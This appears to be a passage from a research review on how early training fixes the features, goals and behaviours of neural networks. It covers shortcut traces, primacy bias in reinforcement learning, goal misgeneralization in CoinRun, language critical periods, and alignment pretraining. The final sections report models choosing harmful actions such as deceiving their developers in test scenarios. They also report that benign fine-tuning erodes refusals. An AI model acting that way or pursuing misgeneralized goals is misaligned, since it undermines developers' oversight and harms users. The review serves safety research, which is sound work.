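The effect does not require the two early phases to have different digits. When both phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other, all five pairs matched in accuracy and had an average score of 0.162.

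This persistence would be expected if the networks soon fitted nearly all of the common training data, because the residual would then be close to zero and Mutlu used no weight decay that could slowly reduce what remained. Replacing ReLU units with LeakyReLU units, which still pass on a small gradient when their input is negative, lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, though the drop was not significant by the usual statistical tests. Units that had stopped responding may therefore have preserved some of the difference.

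The score is hard to interpret because Mutlu reports no control pairs that shared the same history and differed only in random noise. Tiny disturbances early in training can send networks to different basins, so some of the difference might come from that general sensitivity rather than from the order of the tasks.

MNIST is also an easy dataset, and networks can reach 98% accuracy on it with many different internal solutions. The experiment included no shortcut and no conflict test, so the score is not evidence that either network preferred a particular feature. New classifiers trained on the two networks' frozen activity did almost equally well with 500 examples per digit, and differed by 0.6 percentage points with 50 per digit. The early phases may have had lasting effects, but they had not removed much information about the digits.

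Such traces can nevertheless affect later learning. Dolgova and colleagues show why with two networks that give identical outputs. Suppose each network takes one training step on a picture $x'$, changing only its last layer. The output on another picture $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\,\eta\,\bigl(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')\bigr)\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$. Since the outputs agree, $g$ is the same in both networks. But $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which measures how similar the two pictures look to the layer below, may differ. The networks can then disagree after a single step. CKA compares these same products, after centring and rescaling them, so a low CKA just before the last layer is a sign that two networks may respond differently to new data.

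The network trained on retextured and then ordinary ImageNet pictures appears to be a real case of this. It gave shape answers about as often as a network trained only on ordinary pictures, but it was more accurate on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects (25.6% against 23.8%) and on corrupted photographs (42.3% against 39.8%). Kirichenko and colleagues infer that it had kept better shape features but that its last layer gave more weight to texture.

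Traces of a shortcut are more of a concern than traces of a useful feature. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) looks for them by amplifying what remains of the shortcut in a network's internal activity and passing the result to the original last layer. If the shortcut then affects the answers again, the network could still use it. On images of birds, celebrities, dogs and skin, this test gave different information from measuring accuracy or checking whether a decoder could read the shortcut. A decoder may find information that the last layer does not use. A network with good accuracy on a conflict test may still have a shortcut that a modest change in the weights would bring back.

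The most direct test would be to take a repaired network and one that had never learned the shortcut, and train both on data that favour the shortcut. If the repaired network adopted the shortcut sooner, the traces of the shortcut would matter for its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had both kinds of network but did not run this test.

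## Evidence from reinforcement learning and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from fairly small networks trained on datasets chosen in advance. When an agent is trained by reward, its behaviour partly determines the data it learns from. Language models learn from text that is far more varied than any of the datasets used to train these smaller classifiers. Either difference could change how early a choice of feature becomes fixed. Most research on timing in these systems measures skill or the stability of a network's internal activity. Few studies test which of two rival features a network uses, and the main exceptions are experiments on a video game called CoinRun and on English grammar.

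### Why an agent's early choice could last longer

When an experimenter changes a classifier's data, the new examples arrive whatever the network predicts. An agent learns about a newly rewarded goal only when it happens to pursue it. Suppose that an agent chooses between two goals and picks the newly rewarded one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is an adjustable number. The new goal earns a reward of 1 and the old one earns nothing, so the average reward is $p$. Following its gradient gives

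$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p\,(1-p)$$

A classifier that sees the right answer every time, and trains on cross-entropy, instead has

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1-p$$

When $p$ is small, the classifier makes a large error and learns quickly, but the agent rarely tries the new goal, so its gradient almost vanishes.

| Probability of the new choice at the switch | Time until it reaches 50%, agent | Time until it reaches 50%, classifier |
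|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 13 | about 3 |
| 1% | about 108 | about 6 |
| 0.1% | about 1,013 | about 8 |

These times are calculated from the two equations, not measured in an experiment, and they ignore random noise. Many algorithms reward varied behaviour, which keeps $p$ from becoming tiny, and an agent may reach the new goal by chance while pursuing the old one. Both would shorten the delay. But the calculation shows how an agent could keep an outdated goal for a long time even if its network could easily learn the new one.

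### Primacy bias

The best-known evidence that early experience harms agents concerns how skilled they become. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with SAC, an algorithm that stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. In one condition, the agent collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

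No engineer would train that way, but replay favours early experience in ordinary use too. If the buffer keeps everything and the algorithm makes $R$ updates per step with $b$ samples each, an experience collected at step $s$ comes up about

$$R\,b\,\ln\frac{T}{s}$$

times by step $T$. Experience from 1% of the way through training therefore comes up about 6.6 times as often as experience from the halfway point. A higher replay ratio $R$ also means more training on the little data available at the start.

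Nikishin and colleagues tested whether a badly trained agent fails because it collects bad data. Their agent made nine updates per step and performed poorly. They gave its stored experience to a fresh agent with the same settings, which soon approached the best possible performance. The failing agent's data were evidently good enough, but its network had been unable to learn from them. The fresh agent also collected its own experience, so the test does not completely separate the effect of bad data from the network's inability to learn.

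To remedy this, they reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. The new weights then train equally often on all the data collected before the reset, so the earliest data lose their advantage. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Algorithm and tasks | What the resets cover | Score without resets | Score with resets |
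|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

Emptying the buffer as well seriously hurt performance. The agent already succeeded without resets on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, and resets brought no major benefit there.

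Later work has found limits to this remedy. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resetting alone is not enough, and that resetting more often can even make the bias worse. Its method also replays old experience less and less often and expands the network during training. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents lose the most plasticity, their remaining ability to learn from new data, very early in training, and that noisy observations make the loss worse. The drop became smaller after each successive reset. This suggests that part of the problem is the small, poor set of data available at the start, since a network reset later is just as new but has more data to learn from.

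Nobody has yet established the cause of plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) notes that none of the proposed warning signs explains it consistently across settings. It is also unclear what these results imply for the choice of goal. The robot that trained too long on its first 100 data points ran badly, but the experiment does not show that it was pursuing something other than running.

### The coin or the end of the level

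The CoinRun experiments do test rival features. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a game where they had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and going to the coin worked equally well in training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end. They could still get past the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were following the wrong feature.

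The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Randomizing the coin on just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing it on more levels reduced it further. An agent that only goes right will miss some of these coins, so it cannot earn the full reward without learning to use the coin's position. Image networks also learned a neglected feature much better when the shortcut failed on just 1% of their training pictures.

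*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins anywhere else. However, Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agents found it more often in new places, but still partly relied on its usual location until the region was quite large.

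Different parts of a CoinRun agent can also learn different features. The actor, which selects actions, had learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor, had learned to assign high value to the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest near that wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it and continued right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate had peaked before the wall. If the reward later changed, one part might adapt before the other.

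Each agent in these experiments trained on one fixed mixture of levels, so the results do not show when the choice became settled or whether later training could reverse it. *CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to testing a change midway through training. Its agent first trained with the coin at the right, then continued to learn, without reward, on levels with randomly placed coins. It reportedly went on to pursue the coin. However, the agent used an algorithm designed to work out which goal its training had left ambiguous, so its success is only weak evidence about ordinary training.

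A more direct test would keep the reward the same, move the coins partway through training, and compare the agent with one trained from scratch on only the new levels. Reversal might be fairly easy in CoinRun, because an agent that runs to the right collects some of the coins by accident. A goal that the agent never reaches by accident would be harder to learn.

### Reward training after pretraining

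Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models already pretrained on huge amounts of text. The reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether what a model learned in pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can add.

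They measured the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance on a single attempt. This chance can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 100% and lowers the other to zero. Its average accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem within 50 attempts falls from over 99% to 50%.

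In a small version of the experiment, a network first learned handwritten digits from a very uneven set, in which the most common digit made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest about 3%. It then trained on rewards for correct answers. Its chance of success over several attempts eventually shrank, even when the reward training emphasised rare digits. The chance did not shrink in networks that started from random weights. The more uneven the first stage was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

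Nguyen and colleagues found that training large language models with rewards on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easier ones. They also found that the trained models stayed close to a linear approximation around their pretrained weights and that their internal activity changed little, and concluded that this training mostly reuses existing features. The smaller gains on harder problems may also have a simpler cause, the one in the equation for the agent, because a model that almost never solves a problem almost never receives a reward for it. For example, a network pretrained on an uneven set of digits may give the rare ones almost no chance, whereas a network with random weights gives each of the ten digits a reasonable chance.

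Training on hard problems expanded what the models could solve, but long training on them made the models forget easier ones. Pretraining therefore slowed the new learning without preventing it. These results concern skill rather than choice of feature, because the easy and hard problems do not compete to predict the same answer.

### What settles in the first 1% of pretraining

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many points during training, and their results appear to show that features become fixed very early. Their paper, *Features have life history. And we should care*, uses "feature" to mean a pattern in the model's internal activity, not a property of the input that predicts an answer. They extracted these patterns with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few patterns chosen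 from a large collection. For each pattern, they tracked which pieces of text activate it and the direction in which it pushes the model's activity.

One study examined two models, of 160 million and 410 million parameters, at seven points in training and identified about 50 persistent patterns in each. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73% of these were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one, and they were already activated by much the same text as at the end of training. The patterns' directions were still almost random at that point and kept changing for most of training.

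Removing all 51 persistent patterns from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, from about 2.9. Removing 49 similar but less persistent patterns raised it by 0.57. Keeping the persistent patterns but restoring their directions from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96, about as much as removing them. What a pattern responds to may therefore settle early, while its effect on the model's predictions still has to be learned.

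The early date partly reflects how Stecher and colleagues selected the patterns. They required each to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start, which excludes any that appeared after step 40,000. Most other patterns did not last. Among those present at step 1,000 in the smaller model, the quarter whose activity was spread most evenly over the text was the most durable, but only 43% of that quarter survived to the end.

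The study therefore measures stability under the same data, without a conflict test. A model could keep detecting two rival features from step 1,000 onwards while changing which one determines its answer.

### When runs with different seeds part

Other results from the same family of models show important changes long after step 1,000. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned it, but at different points in training, and some smaller models had not learned it by the end.

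In each successful run, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words or symbols the model draws on. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads, the units that carry out attention, from the checkpoint just after the jump and copied them into the model from the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could evidently already do the rest of the task.

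Two runs become visibly different at the jump, but their outcomes may have been fixed earlier. A run's starting weights might determine that it will learn the task late, or random noise might determine this shortly before the jump. Training copies of the run from several points before the jump would help distinguish these cases.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that outcomes can still diverge after pretraining. They made 80 versions of a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them all on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions learned to give valid answers, while others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned to give valid answers with every random seed.

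All 80 versions shared most of their pretrained weights, so the difference must have come from what happened after pretraining. Replacing whole layers is a much larger disturbance than changing the data order. But copies of byte-level language models made halfway through training came to disagree considerably even when no layers were replaced.

These tasks measure skill, as does an addition task on which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each model size. The runs fell into separate groups of successes and failures. Their grammar task measures a choice between rival rules. When 90% of the supporting sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, most three-layer models scored around 70% on the conflict test, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent, but they did not all choose the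 same rule. These scores come from the end of training. In earlier work on this task by Qin and colleagues, however, all the runs on the original data first followed the linear rule and diverged only later.

### Is there a critical period for a second language?

People generally learn a second language less well if they start after early childhood, and adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language entirely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show the same patterns. The researchers trained two kinds of model, each with about 130 million parameters, on either German and English or Finnish and English. One group was trained on both languages from the start, and another finished the first language before beginning the second. Both groups were trained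 on the same amount of data in each language.

Unlike people, models that started English later ended up about as good at it as those that had seen it from the start, or better. The models also differed from people in rapidly forgetting most of their first language when training on it stopped. Extending training from 6 to 48 epochs per language did not entrench the first language.

Constantinescu and colleagues produced a more human-like pattern by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most to the first language, as measured by Fisher information. The penalty preserved some of the first language but made the models worse at the second, even with further training. A critical period therefore appeared when the researchers deliberately reduced plasticity, but did not arise from learning the first language alone.

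They also started the second language with a new optimiser, the part of the training procedure that calculates each update. This may have helped, just as raising the learning rate helped image networks recover from early blur. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) introduces the second language at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000, and warns that a falling learning rate would disadvantage a language introduced late.

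*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. Harwani and Zheng trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. Models that started with something other than English ended with a higher loss on English text than those that started with English. However, the models that started with English were trained on far more English in total. Constantinescu and colleagues also found that models trained only on English did best, so the two results may well agree. Harwani and Zheng also continued the original learning-rate schedule through the switch, which could have held back the models that switched to English late.

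Their smaller experiments give better evidence of lasting harm. Simple image networks first learned random labels, then trained mainly on the correct task until their performance levelled off. Narrow networks still performed worse than networks of the same width that had started with the correct task, but the gap almost disappeared in wide networks. Spare capacity may therefore help a network learn new material without rebuilding what it learned first.

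### A lost language that is easier to relearn

A language can leave traces even after it is forgotten. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, imitating the experience of children adopted from abroad. In one set of models, switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to about chance within 4,000 updates. These models eventually recognised French as well as models trained only on French (93.6% versus 93.7% accuracy).

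Their internal activity still resembled that of German models slightly more than the activity of French-only models did. The resemblance was concentrated in the lowest 4 of the 12 layers in the part of the network that processes sound, and it did not fade with further training on French. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace left by the first language was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on that language and slightly weaker after 8,400.

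When Plantinga and colleagues retrained the models on their lost first language, the models learned it 14% faster than ones that had never heard it. The advantage persisted over models that had started with a related language, but disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model without the early exposure. A network's behaviour can therefore change completely while earlier learning still affects how quickly it changes back. A similar test could show whether a network repaired after learning a shortcut would easily pick it up again. But two languages are not rival features, because each predicts the right answer for different recordings.

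### Adding safety data at different points

Experiments with safety data come closer to testing whether early training fixes a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which it had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers.

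Without extra documents, the model chose the harmful action in 45% of scenarios. When documents about good behaviour made up about 1% of the text throughout training, the rate fell to 9%. Documents about bad behaviour raised it from 45% to 51%. On a separate set of scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about good behaviour reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

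They then gave some models the documents only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, and others in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Before any further training, these late additions changed the models' answers more than additions throughout training did, although they used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning to make them helpful and safe assistants. Afterward, the rate of harmful choices was 13.2% for models that had seen good examples throughout training and 15.2% for those that had seen them only in the final stage. Each condition had a single training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Bad examples spread throughout training did not make the fine-tuned model worse than the model without extra documents, but some of the late additions caused an increase in harmful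 choices that remained after fine-tuning.

These results are evidence that this kind of behaviour does not become fixed early in training. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text changed its answers after a comparatively small amount of new material. However, the late documents were highly concentrated, and the researchers had raised the learning rate again for the last 50 billion tokens. The test sets two actions against each other but does not identify two features that predicted the training text equally well, so it measures a choice of behaviour more than a choice of feature.

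Sam and colleagues, who varied when safety material entered the training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, also tested whether its effects survive when the finished models are fine-tuned on ordinary mathematical problems. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even though the problems are harmless. With ordinary text generation, the models that were first trained on safety material after 20% of the text were the safest after fine-tuning. With the steering method, an early start was still best.

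Introducing safety material earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity. This may explain why the steering method benefited from an early start, since it depends on the model distinguishing harmful text. The amount of safety material alone cannot explain the pattern, because adding more did not consistently make the models safer. The mathematical fine-tuning was a mild test of durability because it never rewarded harmful answers. Fine-tuning all the models on data that favours harmful answers would show whether an early start makes the safer behaviour harder to reverse.
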